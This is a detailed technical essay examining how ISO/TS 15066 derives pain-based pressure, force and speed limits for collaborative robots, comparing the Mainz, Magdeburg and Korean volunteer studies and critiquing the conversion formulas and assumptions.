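Suppose eight workers first feel pain at pressures of 60, 80, 100, 120, 140, 160, 200 and 240 N/cm². The 75th percentile is 180 N/cm², midway between the sixth and seventh values, and six of the eight workers would feel pain at that pressure. A limit that protected six of the eight from pain would have to be at the 25th percentile, which is 90 N/cm².

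Designing for a high percentile is cautious when the people most at risk have high values. For example, a safeguard designed for the 95th percentile of hand speed protects all but the fastest 5 per cent of people. With pain thresholds, the people most at risk have low values, so a limit set at a higher percentile protects fewer people.

Taken literally, this means that about three quarters of the Mainz volunteers had already reported pain at or below the pressure that became the limit. This fits badly with the purpose of the limits, since Fraunhofer IFF gives the onset of pain as the worst consequence that ISO/TS 15066 allows, and DGUV's *Pain threshold map* also says that the pain threshold defines the accepted strain. Nelson Shea of Universal Robots called the values "conservative" in 2016, according to Control Design, which is true compared with the load that breaks a bone but not compared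 with the load at which a typical volunteer first felt pain.

The note gives the percentile but no reason for it. One can defend the choice as a way to tolerate some pain rather than prevent it, because a pinch should be rare and the pain at onset is slight. Using the 25th percentile would have cut the limits to between about a third and three fifths of their present values, and the robots would have had to move more gently.

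A test group with more women would probably have had a lower 75th percentile at most points, since women's thresholds tend to be lower. Muttray and colleagues left ISO to decide whether the limits should account for sex and occupation, and the published limits come from the whole group. The researchers did recommend using the values for the non-dominant hand. ISO/TS 15066 lists values for both hands, with 300 N/cm² for the pad of the dominant index finger and 270 N/cm² for the non-dominant one, although there is no way to predict which hand a robot will trap.

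### Whether the limit prevents injury

Passing the pain threshold matters less if the contact causes no injury. The researchers inspected the skin after every press. They recorded 173 cases of reddening, 12 slight grazes, 16 bruises and 10 other irritations in 12,047 measurements on 101 people, including one woman they later withdrew from the study. The bruises affected ten people, mostly women, and appeared only on the pelvis, thigh and calf. Most were 1 to 2 cm across, and all healed. The first press at a point never left a bruise or graze, so the researchers concluded that the damage was cumulative.

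The researchers judged that the measured thresholds are probably safe limits for pinching healthy people. They also argued that a robot is unlikely to trap the same part of the same person's body twice in quick succession, because somebody should investigate the first incident.

The limits rest on a broader claim than this evidence supports. Each person in the experiment stopped the plunger at their own pain threshold, but the limit is the same for everyone, so it is well above a sensitive person's threshold. At the thigh, the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 67 N/cm² or less, and the limit is 250 N/cm², nearly four times as high. The experiment never deliberately exposed anyone to a load so far above their own threshold.

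The bruises are also a reason for caution. In 10 of the 16 cases, no recorded press at that spot had exceeded the study's 75th percentile for that part of the body. A 65-year-old woman developed a bruise on her pelvis after two presses that peaked at 54 and 76 N/cm². The limit there is now 210 N/cm². Repeated contact below the limit can therefore bruise people. The study did not test whether a single contact at the limit would bruise a sensitive person.

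### The force limits

The force limits have a separate origin. According to a note to the table, they come from an independent organisation's review of 188 sources, and research more specific to collaborative robots will replace them. Each limit applies to a whole body region, so the back of the hand and the fingertip share a limit of 140 N.

The force limits are also meant to prevent a different harm. They are set to keep contact below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which the note refers to, and to prevent bleeding wounds and fractures. Crash researchers use this scale, and level 1 is a minor injury such as a bruise. This is close to the insurers' 2009 criterion. The table therefore combines a pressure limit derived from pain with a force limit derived from injury, although its stated criterion is the onset of pain.

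At 24 of the 29 points, the force limit is higher than the pain threshold of the least sensitive person in the Mainz study. On the back of the non-dominant hand, for example, the highest threshold was 119 N, but the limit is 140 N. If a robot had pressed the study's plunger against that spot with 140 N, all 100 volunteers would have felt pain.

The pressure limit rules out that case, because a robot has to meet both limits. On the back of the hand, a median force of 44 N went with a median peak pressure of 141 N/cm². If the peak rises in proportion to the force, the plunger reaches the pressure limit of 190 N/cm² at about 60 N, well below the force limit of 140 N. A broad, padded surface spreads the load much better, so it can reach the force limit first. The more a designer rounds and pads a robot, the more its safety depends on the force limit, which nobody had measured for this purpose.

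The researchers had good reason not to offer the forces they measured as a replacement. Those forces are reliable, but they were measured with a plunger whose face was about 2 cm², and people can bear a larger force when it is spread over a larger area. Finding replacement values required new experiments with a blunt probe, and later measurements disagree with some of the provisional values.

### Impacts and the head

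The Mainz study covered only slow pinches. The impact limits come from doubling the pinch limits, although Control Design credits them to the study too. For the back of the non-dominant hand, the pressure limit is 190 N/cm² for a pinch and 380 N/cm² for an impact, and the force limit is 140 N for a pinch and 280 N for an impact.

People can bear a higher load in an impact than in a pinch, but there is little evidence for a factor of exactly two. According to a note to the table, studies show that impact limits can be at least twice as high as those for pinching, so two is a cautious choice if those studies hold for every part of the body. The specification applies the same factor to a fingertip, a shin and an abdomen, and to both force and pressure, which suggests a rule of thumb. DGUV still says that the earlier limits and "applied estimated factors" need to be checked against experimental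 values, and later experiments found ratios that vary widely between body parts.

The table gives pinch limits for the forehead, temple and jaw muscle but marks the multiplier as not applicable, so it permits no impact value for the head or face. The specification also requires designers to prevent contact with the skull, forehead, eyes, ears, face and larynx wherever reasonably practicable.

Pain is a poor guide to danger in places like the temple, the eye and the larynx. The bone at the temple is thin and has little tissue over it, which is partly why the Mainz team pressed more slowly there. A contact that is harmless on the cheek can damage an eye. Nobody could responsibly measure the pain threshold of an eye or a larynx, so the rule for them had to come from judgement. The rule is also uneven, since the neck muscle does have a multiplier of two, although physicians advising a later study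 considered the same spot too dangerous for impact tests.

### Why pain, and KAN's objection

Early drafts of ISO/TS 15066 set the limit at the onset of injury, and later drafts moved it to the onset of pain, according to *How safety levels are decided for cobots*, a blog post by the robot gripper maker Robotiq. This change lowered the permitted forces and made the robots slower.

Pain is a practical criterion because researchers can measure it on living people without seriously hurting them. An ethics committee can approve a test that volunteers stop at the first twinge, but not one that continues until a bone breaks. Pain also usually comes before injury, as the first presses in the Mainz tests showed, so a limit based on it should leave some margin. And workers would be unlikely to accept a robot that regularly hurt them, even if it never injured them.

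The weakness of the pain threshold is that, as DGUV notes, it varies between people and within one person over time. Muttray and colleagues similarly point out that their own results, though expressed in newtons, stand in for a human sensation.

KAN's objection starts from how machinery standards grade injuries. According to Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)*, they use two classes, S1 for reversible injuries and S2 for irreversible injuries or death. S1 therefore includes both a small bruise and a broken arm that heals. The study for KAN proposed two milder classes. S0 would cover minor bruises and swellings that heal without treatment, and H would cover harmless contact, with the onset of pain as the boundary between them. Under this scheme, a pinch at the pressure limit falls outside the harmless class for about three quarters of the Mainz volunteers.

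KAN accepted that research on pain is necessary for finding the boundary, but argued that a standard should define its classes by the physical load that causes pain, not by the pain itself. An inspector can measure the load with an instrument, and the result doesn't depend on who is standing next to the robot. If pain defined the classes, the same contact could count as harmless for one worker and as an injury for another.

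ISO/TS 15066 partly meets this demand, since its table contains pressures and forces that anyone can check. The objection has less force against how those values are chosen, because somebody has to decide which load is low enough by referring to some effect on people, whether pain, a bruise or a fracture. The study for KAN also found no physical quantity that could serve as a general limit for every kind of load and every part of the body. For many kinds of load, researchers did not yet know which quantities, or combinations of them, determine the harm.

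## Turning a force limit into a speed limit

A robot's controller cannot set the force of a collision in advance, because the force depends partly on the person and arises only on contact. In the model behind ISO/TS 15066, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first contact when an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a hand that is free to move. A controller that updates a thousand times a second has only about four updates in which to respond before the peak. It can control the arm's speed before contact, so the specification has a formula that converts each force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstructed this formula step by step and examined its assumptions.

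### Two masses and a spring

The model treats a collision as movement along one line. The robot is a block of mass m_R that arrives at speed v, and the body part is a block of mass m_H at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue. Both masses are effective masses, meaning the inertia of the robot or body part in the direction of the collision.

1. On contact, the tissue slows the robot down and pushes the body part along. Compression is greatest when both move at the same speed, v_c. The total momentum has not changed, so m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v_c.
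2. The robot arrived with a kinetic energy of ½ m_R v². At greatest compression, the two masses together have ½ (m_R + m_H) v_c². Replacing v_c with its value from the momentum equation and subtracting gives a difference of ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the "reduced mass".
3. That difference is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / 2k.
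4. With F at its permitted maximum, ½ μ v² = F² / 2k. Solving for v gives the highest permissible speed:

```
v = F / √(μk),   where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H
```

(Zanella and colleagues also print a version in terms of the spring's energy, but it has lost a factor of two and has the energy outside the square root.)

Doubling the force limit doubles the permissible speed. Mass and stiffness have less effect because they are under a square root. The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, and nearly equals it when the other is much heavier.

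### The chest and the hand

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for 12 body regions. The chest has a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The hand has 75 N/mm and 0.6 kg. Both have a pinch limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for an impact. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the formula gives:

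```
Chest:  μ = 10 × 40 / 50    = 8 kg        v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000)      ≈ 0.63 m/s
Hand:   μ = 10 × 0.6 / 10.6 ≈ 0.566 kg    v = 280 / √(0.566 × 75,000)  ≈ 1.36 m/s
```

The robot may hit the hand at more than twice the speed allowed for the chest, although the hand is three times as stiff. The hand is so light that the blow knocks it away before much energy enters the tissue. The hand's tissue absorbs about 0.5 joules and compresses by 4 mm, while the chest absorbs 1.6 joules and compresses by 11 mm.

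These speeds are relative, so they include the person's own movement. Someone who walks at 1.6 m/s into a stationary arm of this effective mass exceeds the chest limit.

The robot's effective mass includes whatever it carries, so picking up a 5 kg part in the example raises it from 10 to 15 kg.

| Contact | Force limit | Speed at 10 kg | Speed at 15 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
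| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 1.36 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 0.28 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 0.16 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

The payload hardly affects the speed limit for hitting a free hand. Under the formula, a robot of any mass may hit a free hand at 1.32 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that a heavy robot keeps most of its energy after the blow and can do further harm with it. In the 10 kg example, the arm is still moving at about 1.28 m/s when the tissue reaches its greatest compression. If the hand then meets a wall, the contact becomes a pinch at roughly eight times the speed permitted for a pinch.

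### When the body part cannot move away

For a pinch, the specification lowers the force limit but, according to Zanella and colleagues, doesn't change the rest of the model. An engineer who follows it literally would use 140 N and still use a hand mass of 0.6 kg, which gives a permissible speed of 0.68 m/s. But a hand lying on a table can't recoil, so m_H should be treated as infinite. The reduced mass then equals the robot's full effective mass, and the permissible speed falls to 0.16 m/s. An arm that hit the trapped hand at 0.68 m/s would press on it with nearly 590 N, more than four times the limit.

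This is the most dangerous mistake in the conversion, and it is easy to make because the force limit is correct. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) had already avoided it in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* by treating the trapped hand as immovable. They arrived at speed limits of 0.13 m/s for one commercial arm and 0.16 m/s for another.

Assuming that every contact traps the person makes the speed limit too low for contacts that don't. For a free hand and a 10 kg robot, it cuts the permitted speed by a factor of eight. A designer can avoid this only by showing that there is nothing nearby to trap the hand against.

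The speed limit also depends on which body part the robot might hit. Zanella and colleagues note that a system without human tracking has to assume the most sensitive region, typically the face. The face has a force limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. Its force limit is not doubled for impacts, so a 10 kg robot could move at only 0.14 m/s. It is usually better to arrange the workspace so that heads stay out of the arm's reach, which the specification calls for anyway.

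### Contact area

The force in the formula must also stay within the pressure limit. If the load spreads evenly, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the pressure limit for an impact is 380 N/cm², so a tool that touches 0.5 cm² of skin may exert 190 N, and the 10 kg robot may move at 0.92 m/s. At 0.74 cm², the permitted force reaches the force limit of 280 N, and a larger contact area doesn't allow a higher speed. DGUV (2019) plots permitted force against contact area, and the curve starts as a straight line whose slope is the pressure limit.

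Zanella and colleagues, however, advise that a designer who can show a contact area of 2 cm² may double the speed, because they hold that the force limits assume an area of at most 1 cm². This would be unsafe for the back of the hand, where the force limit already restricts the speed at 1 cm². Doubling that speed would produce 560 N, twice the limit. The force limits also came from a separate review of injuries, not from multiplying a pressure by an area.

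Even below the force limit, multiplying pressure by area can give too high a force, because real contacts don't spread the load evenly. For the plunger in the Mainz pain study, this calculation gives a pinch limit of 361 N on the back of the hand, but accounting for the pressure peaks at the plunger's edges gives about 60 N. For a trapped hand and a 10 kg robot, the 60 N limit lowers the permissible speed from 0.16 to 0.07 m/s.

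### How heavy the robot is

The specification takes the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. This simple rule gives the same mass everywhere in the robot's reach, but the true effective mass depends on where the robot is pushed and in which direction. For a single rigid 12 kg link, hinged at one end and with no payload, the rule always gives 6 kg. Pushing sideways on the free end actually feels like pushing 4 kg. Pushing sideways on the middle feels like pushing 16 kg, because the push has less leverage. Pushing along the link towards the hinge doesn't move it at all.

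The exact effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow:

```
m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)
```

Here u is the collision direction, M describes how the arm's mass resists joint movement, and J (the Jacobian) relates joint movement to the movement of the contact point. The calculation requires an accurate model of the robot and a prediction of the collision direction.

Zanella and colleagues compared the two estimates for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no tool attached. They calculated the exact mass at points 5 cm apart throughout the arm's reach, in 20 directions at each point. The simple rule gives 5.5 kg throughout. On average, it limited the speed for a chest impact to 57 per cent of what the exact mass allowed, and for a hand impact to 90 per cent. Both ratios are what one would expect if the arm typically behaved like a mass of about 1.6 kg.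 (The paper's absolute speeds for the hand are higher than a limit of 280 N allows, but the ratios don't depend on the force limit.)

So the simple rule is usually too strict, and more so for the chest than for the hand. But we can't judge the worst posture from an average. Wherever the exact mass exceeds the estimate, the rule permits too high a speed, and a person could be standing there.

Svarny and colleagues found that the specification's formula overestimates the impact force in some positions and underestimates it in others. They drove two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force sensor fixed to a table and recorded 934 impacts. The sensor's spring had the stiffness that the specification gives for a hand. The force varied by more than 100 per cent across the workspace and was lower further out and higher up. For the UR10e at 0.3 m/s, the formula predicts 318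 N everywhere, but the equation they fitted to their measurements gives about 390 N at 0.70 m from the base and 0.14 m up, and about 210 N at 0.89 m from the base and 0.46 m up.

Effective mass may not explain all of this variation, because both robots reacted during the impact. The UR10e sprang back so quickly that it never trapped the sensor against the table underneath. Svarny and colleagues therefore argue that the impact limit of 280 N could apply to this arm. At 0.8 m out and 0.4 m up, this would permit 0.36 m/s, nearly three times the formula's 0.13 m/s. The higher speed depends on the controller reacting correctly every time, and the result holds only for downward movements of the arms tested. Svarny and colleagues recommend measuring forces at each installation.

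Engineers can also measure effective mass directly. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a test in which a pendulum with a 1 kg weight and a force sensor swings into a resting arm. The arm's effective mass is the force added up over the duration of the impact, divided by the speed the impact gives the struck point.

A more ambitious idea is to make the robot behave as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that adjusts how the arm yields to outside forces. They use the lower apparent mass in the formula and obtain higher permitted speeds in simulation. But the arm still has its full mass until the controller has sensed the contact and driven the motors, a delay that a physically lighter arm avoids. The force on a free hand peaks within about 4 milliseconds, which leaves the controller little time to respond. The force on a chest peaks after about 28 milliseconds, which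 leaves it more.

### How heavy the person is

The specification's body masses differ from the masses of the body parts themselves. Zanella and colleagues give the forearm of an average man as about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The only work on body mass in ISO's bibliography for the specification is a 1988 report on male military aviators. Using a large man's mass for a smaller person is cautious, since a heavier body part lowers the permissible speed.

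This adjustment can be large. The thigh has a mass of about 9.8 kg, but the specification assigns it 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, on the grounds that a standing person's leg can't recoil. With the thigh's impact limit of 440 N and stiffness of 50 N/mm, a 10 kg robot may move at up to 0.66 m/s. If the thigh were assigned 9.8 kg, the robot could move at 0.88 m/s. The 0.66 m/s limit is therefore about a quarter too low for a leg that can swing freely, and about right for one that bears weight.

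For the hand, the error can make the speed limit too high. Using a mass of 0.6 kg means assuming that the hand flies back alone, as if the wrist were a loose hinge. If the worker is gripping something and the forearm moves with the hand, the specification's own masses add up to 2.6 kg. The permissible speed then falls from 1.36 to 0.71 m/s, and a robot arm moving at 1.36 m/s would exert about 535 N. In collision tests on pigs' feet, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026, *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*) found more injuries when the foot hung from a heavier pendulum, which represented more of the arm.

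### Tissue as a spring

A linear spring pushes back twice as hard when compressed twice as far, but soft tissue tends to stiffen as it compresses, so no single value of k fits the whole movement. Suppose the force on the chest still reaches 280 N at 11.2 mm, but rises with the square of the depth. The tissue then absorbs about 1.05 joules instead of 1.57, and the permissible speed drops from 0.63 to 0.51 m/s. A linear spring fitted to the end point therefore allows unsafe speeds for such tissue, while one fitted to the steepest part of the curve can be too strict. IFA publishes a conversion table for the force measurements used to check the limits, because the springs in measuring devices do not always match the stiffness of the body region. Later measurements of tissue stiffness are also relevant to the limit values themselves.

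*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) shows that the specification's formula holds whether or not the two bodies bounce apart, because the force peaks at greatest compression, before any rebound. Zanella and colleagues are responding to a common objection that the limit is too conservative because the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, which has no rebound, while real collisions usually involve some. Their argument is convincing for the peak force, although a rebound can still push someone into another hazard.

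### Limiting energy instead of speed

A speed limit for a robot of known effective mass is also an energy limit, since kinetic energy is ½ m v². ISO's 2018 draft on contact between people and machinery lists limiting the mass or velocity of moving parts, "and hence their kinetic energy", as a form of inherently safe design.

Whoever sets an energy limit must state which energy it covers. In the hand example, the arm has 9.2 joules of kinetic energy at contact, but only 0.52 joules compress the tissue. According to Zanella and colleagues, some controllers require the robot's total kinetic energy to stay below what the tissue can absorb. This requirement is right for a trapped hand, but for a free hand it lowers the allowed speed from 1.36 to 0.32 m/s with no benefit.

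A robot's software can enforce an energy limit with a virtual energy tank, which tracks how much energy the controller may still add to the arm. Once the tank is empty, the controller can add no more. The same method can restrain a controller that learns by trial and error. The protection depends on how much energy the tank holds at the start, and a tank that starts with a very large amount satisfies the mathematical conditions for stable contact but still allows a violent movement. Zanella and colleagues add that limiting total energy is not enough, because a robot can release a modest amount dangerously fast. Power, the rate at which the robot delivers energy, needs its own limit.

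### Injury energy or pain

The energy limits discussed so far are derived from force limits, so they have the same strengths and faults. Researchers can instead measure directly how much energy causes an injury. Crash researchers have done this for decades, for example by loading pieces of skull until they break and calculating the energy absorbed. A fracture is a more objective result than a volunteer's report of pain, and it varies less from person to person. Measuring the energy directly also removes the need to estimate tissue stiffness.

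But crash data contain little information about bruises, and borrowing them can also lead to mistakes. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger report in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that two early robotics papers calculated the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash testing, with acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. Because the criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this error makes the result about 300 times too large.

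Energy is also a poor predictor of pain. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle, which causes sharp pain, with a foam ball that delivers the same energy and causes little or none. Pain depends on how concentrated the energy is, so an energy limit must specify a contact area, just as a force limit must.

Kirschner and colleagues dealt with this by measuring injury thresholds for particular shapes. They swung metal impactors at pigs' feet, as stand-ins for human hands, in 1,080 glancing collisions. They found no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 joules with a sharp edge, 1.10 joules with a thin sheet and 2.68 joules with a wedge. For a 10 kg robot, 0.78 joules corresponds to 0.39 m/s, far below the 1.36 m/s that the force limit permits for a free hand. In earlier tests, perpendicular blows caused injuries at less than half the energy of glancing ones, which would bring the robot's speed limit below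 0.28 m/s.

This does not contradict the force limits, which Fraunhofer IFF describes as meant for blunt contact. A designer whose robot holds an edged part is supposed to use the pressure limits, but Kirschner and colleagues consider these impractical because they require precise modelling of the contact. Their own threshold for the edge, 0.78 joules, is weakly supported because the gentlest blow they tried with it was about 0.72 joules. They say the threshold needs checking with weaker blows, and that human skin is unlikely to be tougher than a pig's.

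Pain data are the better basis for limits on blunt contact because they come from living people and cover loads well below those that break bones. For sharp tools, energy thresholds measured with the tool's actual shape are more useful, because the tool can cut someone at a speed that the force limit permits.

ISO's draft technical report on contact with machinery, which went to a vote in 2025, combines the two approaches. For impacts below the shoulders that a person receives at most once a day, it limits the energy to 1.0 J/cm² and the force to 120 N, less than half the robot specification's 280 N for the hand. For impacts at any frequency, the limits are 0.18 J/cm² and 44 N. The draft covers contact areas of 0.8 cm² or more and excludes sharp edges.

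The draft presents the 120 N as the force that the permitted energy generates. On the linear spring model, 0.8 joules over the smallest area produces 120 N only if the tissue has a stiffness of about 9 N/mm, which is softer than any region in the robot specification. In a trapped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the same energy would produce about 350 N. The draft takes its energy and pressure limits from different studies, which may explain the mismatch. ISO referred the draft back to the committee, and it remains unpublished.

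## Repeat measurements and the 2025 revision of the standard

ISO published contact limits in 2016, but only the pinch pressures came from an experiment designed for robot safety. By then, Germany's accident insurers were paying the Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg for new measurements of pain thresholds. These eventually covered both pinches and impacts, with small and broad contacts. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, reported on three studies that the institute ran from 2015 to 2019. The results largely support the standard's limits for the hand, but most volunteers felt pain well below the limits for the chest, abdomen and shoulder.

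### How the Magdeburg team measured pain

The institute tested 112 people at 28 of the standard's 29 points, leaving out the neck muscle on medical advice. For pinches, it used the same type of algometer as the Mainz study. An operator turned a crank until the volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain. For impacts, it used a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg. The operator let it swing against the same spot repeatedly, usually 0.05 m/s faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

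An impact is over before anyone can react to it, so the volunteer can't stop it at the moment of pain. The team therefore placed each threshold halfway between the last painless blow and the first painful one. If the fastest blow, at 1.25 m/s, did not hurt, they recorded its force as the threshold. This understates the thresholds of the least sensitive people.

The team used the square metal plunger from Mainz to find the peak pressures and a new round foam pad, 30 mm across, to find the forces for blunt contact. At every point tested, people could bear more force from the pad than from the plunger, and more in an impact than in a pinch.

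The studies produced about 29,000 results without injuring anyone, but some results come from fewer people than others. At most points below the neck, the pinch forces measured with the pad came from about 40 people, and the impact results came from another 40. Tests on the head involved about 20 people. The pinch pressures came from only 11 people, because the team had meant this group as a control to check its method against the Mainz study.

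### From thresholds to limits

The team later fitted a statistical curve to the thresholds at each point, with a term for the sex of the people tested:

```
ln(limit) = β₀ + β₁x + α ln(q / (1 − q))
```

Here q is the share of people who feel pain at or below the limit, and x is the share of men in the workforce. The other three numbers were fitted to the data. Women tended to feel pain at lower loads, so the team included a sex effect in its limits for 14 of 24 places on the body, counting left and right hands together.

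For a blunt pinch on the thigh, β₀ is 4.39, β₁ is 0.38 and α is 0.29. The team set q to 0.75, because ISO had used the 75th percentile for its pinch pressures, and x to 0.7. This gives about 145 N, and the team proposed a limit of 140 N. Women hold less than 30 per cent of manufacturing jobs in Europe, so the choice of x is slightly cautious. The choice of q matters more and is not cautious. A limit at which only a quarter of an all-female workforce would feel pain is 59 N, whereas the standard allows 220 N.

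| Place | Limits | Pinch pressure | Pinch force | Impact pressure | Impact force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal muscle | ISO/TS 15066 | 140 | 110 | 280 | 220 |
| | Magdeburg | 50 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | ISO/TS 15066 | 190 | 140 | 380 | 280 |
| | Magdeburg | 170 | 150 | 470 | 250 |
| Thigh muscle | ISO/TS 15066 | 250 | 220 | 500 | 440 |
| | Magdeburg | 70 | 140 | 160 | 200 |

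*Pressures in N/cm² and forces in N. The Magdeburg values are the proposed limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male; the ISO values for the hand are those for the non-dominant side.*

The provisional force limits for the hand were good estimates. At eight of the nine points on the hand, the 75th percentile that Behrens and Pliske measured for a pinch was equal to or higher than the standard's limit. Elsewhere on the body, most of the estimates were too high for a limit based on pain. At the front of the shoulder, the standard allows 210 N in a pinch, but the measured 75th percentile was about 70 N.

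### Why the pressures disagree with Mainz

The standard's pinch pressures came from the Mainz study, so the Magdeburg control group should have roughly reproduced them. Instead, the 90th-percentile pressures from Mainz were on average about 2.8 times those of the control group. At the abdomen, they were 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in the control group.

The two teams' forces agreed much better than their pressures. At the jaw muscle, the median pain threshold was 15 N in Mainz and 14 N in Magdeburg, but the median peak pressure was 66 N/cm² in Mainz and 26 N/cm² in Magdeburg. Both teams used the same shape of plunger, so similar forces should have produced similar peak pressures. The volunteers therefore seem to have been similarly sensitive to pain, and the difference probably lies in how the two teams measured or calculated pressure.

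The difference between the two studies may well come from the pressure at the corners of the plunger, which both teams had to estimate because the pressure-sensing film did not cover them. The difference is largest where the soft tissue is thick. There the corners carry much of the load, so the result depends most on the estimates. The Magdeburg team began a computer simulation to check its own estimates but ran out of money, so it does not know whether they are correct.

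The team also argued that the Mainz figure for the abdomen, 335 N/cm², is implausible. If at least 1 cm² of the plunger carried the load evenly, that pressure would require 335 N or more, but Mainz reported a force threshold of 36 N there. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the peak may cover only a few square millimetres and the comparison apparently uses a pressure from the less sensitive people in the group but a typical force.

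The Mainz team's 2014 report gives these pressures as 90th percentiles, but its 2019 journal article gives the same values as 80th percentiles. The Magdeburg team assumed that the 2014 label was right. That fits the abdomen data, where the 75th percentile was only 143 N/cm² and a jump to 335 N/cm² by the 80th would be surprising. If the 2019 label were right, the two studies would disagree even more.

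Eleven people are too few to estimate a 90th percentile, or even a 75th, precisely. For the 75th percentile, the team's 95 per cent confidence interval is 114 to 276 N/cm² on the back of the hand, which includes the standard's 190. But the interval is 37 to 81 at the abdomen and 52 to 106 at the thigh, far below the standard's 140 and 250. Chance alone therefore probably does not explain the gap between the measurements and the standard for the soft parts of the body.

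Two studies from Kyung Hee University in South Korea also produced values closer to Magdeburg's. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) measured 90 men at 15 points. Its 90th percentiles were on average about 20 per cent higher than the values implied for men by the Magdeburg control group. The value at the abdomen was 122 N/cm², well above the control group's 71 for men but far below 335.

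*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured pain thresholds at all 29 points in 40 men in their twenties. The 75th percentile for pain onset was 39 N/cm² at the abdomen, 71 at the thigh and 148 on the back of the non-dominant hand. These values are close to the Magdeburg limits of 50, 70 and 170, although a group of men should have had higher thresholds than a mixed group.

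Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressures do not represent people's pain thresholds, and they strongly recommended replacing them. The Korean results make that conclusion likely for muscle and other soft tissue, but they do not settle which numbers belong in a standard. A measured peak pressure depends on the size of the sensor's cells and on how much the software smooths the readings, so a limit only makes sense if inspectors measure pressure the same way as the people who derived the limit. If a factory's film reads high, as the film used in Mainz may have done, the factory would reject safe robots under the Magdeburg limits.

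### The factor of two

The Magdeburg impact results can be used to check the rule that people tolerate twice as much in an impact as in a pinch. For force, the ratio of the measured impact limit to the measured pinch limit ranges from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant forefinger and averages about 1.8. For pressure, using the control group, the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 4.7 and averages about 2.4.

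A factor of two is thus about right on average but unreliable for any one place on the body. ISO considered it cautious, but for force the measured ratio is below two at 18 of the 29 points, counting an estimate for the neck. At the abdomen the ratio is 1.3, so doubling the pinch limit there allows too much force. At the fingertips it is 2.6, so doubling the limit makes robots slower than they need to be.

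The ratios also provide a check on the disputed pressures. Dividing Magdeburg's impact limits by Mainz's pinch limits gives a ratio below one at 19 of 29 points. That would mean that most parts of the body tolerate less pressure in a brief blow than in a slow squeeze, which contradicts the force measurements at every point tested. Either one set of pressures is wrong or the two are not comparable.

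The limit for an untested point, such as the neck muscle, depends heavily on assumptions. In 2019 the team assumed that the neck muscle behaves like the jaw muscle and set its impact force limit at 80 N. The later analysis based the limit on the temple instead, which gave 110 N. Both are far below the standard's 300 N.

*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports impact tests on people who were free to move, as they are in most factory collisions. The Magdeburg team had secured each body part with straps and cushions. In the Korean trial, a 13 kg pendulum struck the upper arm and thigh of 37 men with either a wedge or a broad cylinder, at up to 2 m/s. The men's force thresholds for pain were higher than those from Magdeburg but lower than the standard's impact limits.

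Freedom to move is only one possible reason for the higher thresholds. The Korean volunteers were also all men, and the cylinder touched a larger area than the Magdeburg pad. The wedge caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder, as expected if pressure matters as well as force. Behrens was a co-author, so the trial is not a fully independent check. Still, this less artificial test did not support the standard's numbers for these two places either.

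### Pain, tolerance and injury

If most people feel pain below the limits, it matters whether they are also injured. In their pinching trial, Han and colleagues kept increasing the load past the onset of pain until the men could no longer bear it. At the 75th percentile, the force at that point was about 2.4 to 6 times the force at which pain began, depending on the place on the body.

| Place | Onset of pain | Limit in ISO/TS 15066 | Maximum bearable pain |
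|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 23 | 110 | 118 |
| Abdominal muscle | 39 | 140 | 167 |
| Thigh muscle | 71 | 250 | 267 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 148 | 190 | 668 |

*Pinch pressures in N/cm². The first and last columns are 75th percentiles for 40 young men.*

On the back of the hand, the standard's limit is slightly above the onset of pain, roughly as intended. At the jaw, abdomen and thigh, it is close to the most pressure these men could tolerate. Han and colleagues' own measurements show that the standard's pressure limits allow robots to exceed the onset of pain, yet their paper describes limits based on pain onset as overly conservative for productivity.

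They propose basing limits on maximum bearable pain, because few of the men had more than reddened skin or minor bruises and a specialist judged that none needed treatment. (The paper says that no skin reaction reached grade 3 on its 0-to-5 scale, but it also prints photographs labeled grade 3.) This evidence gives the proposal limited support. The men were young and healthy, and, as in Mainz, each ended the test at his own limit, so the results do not show what the same load would do to a more sensitive worker.

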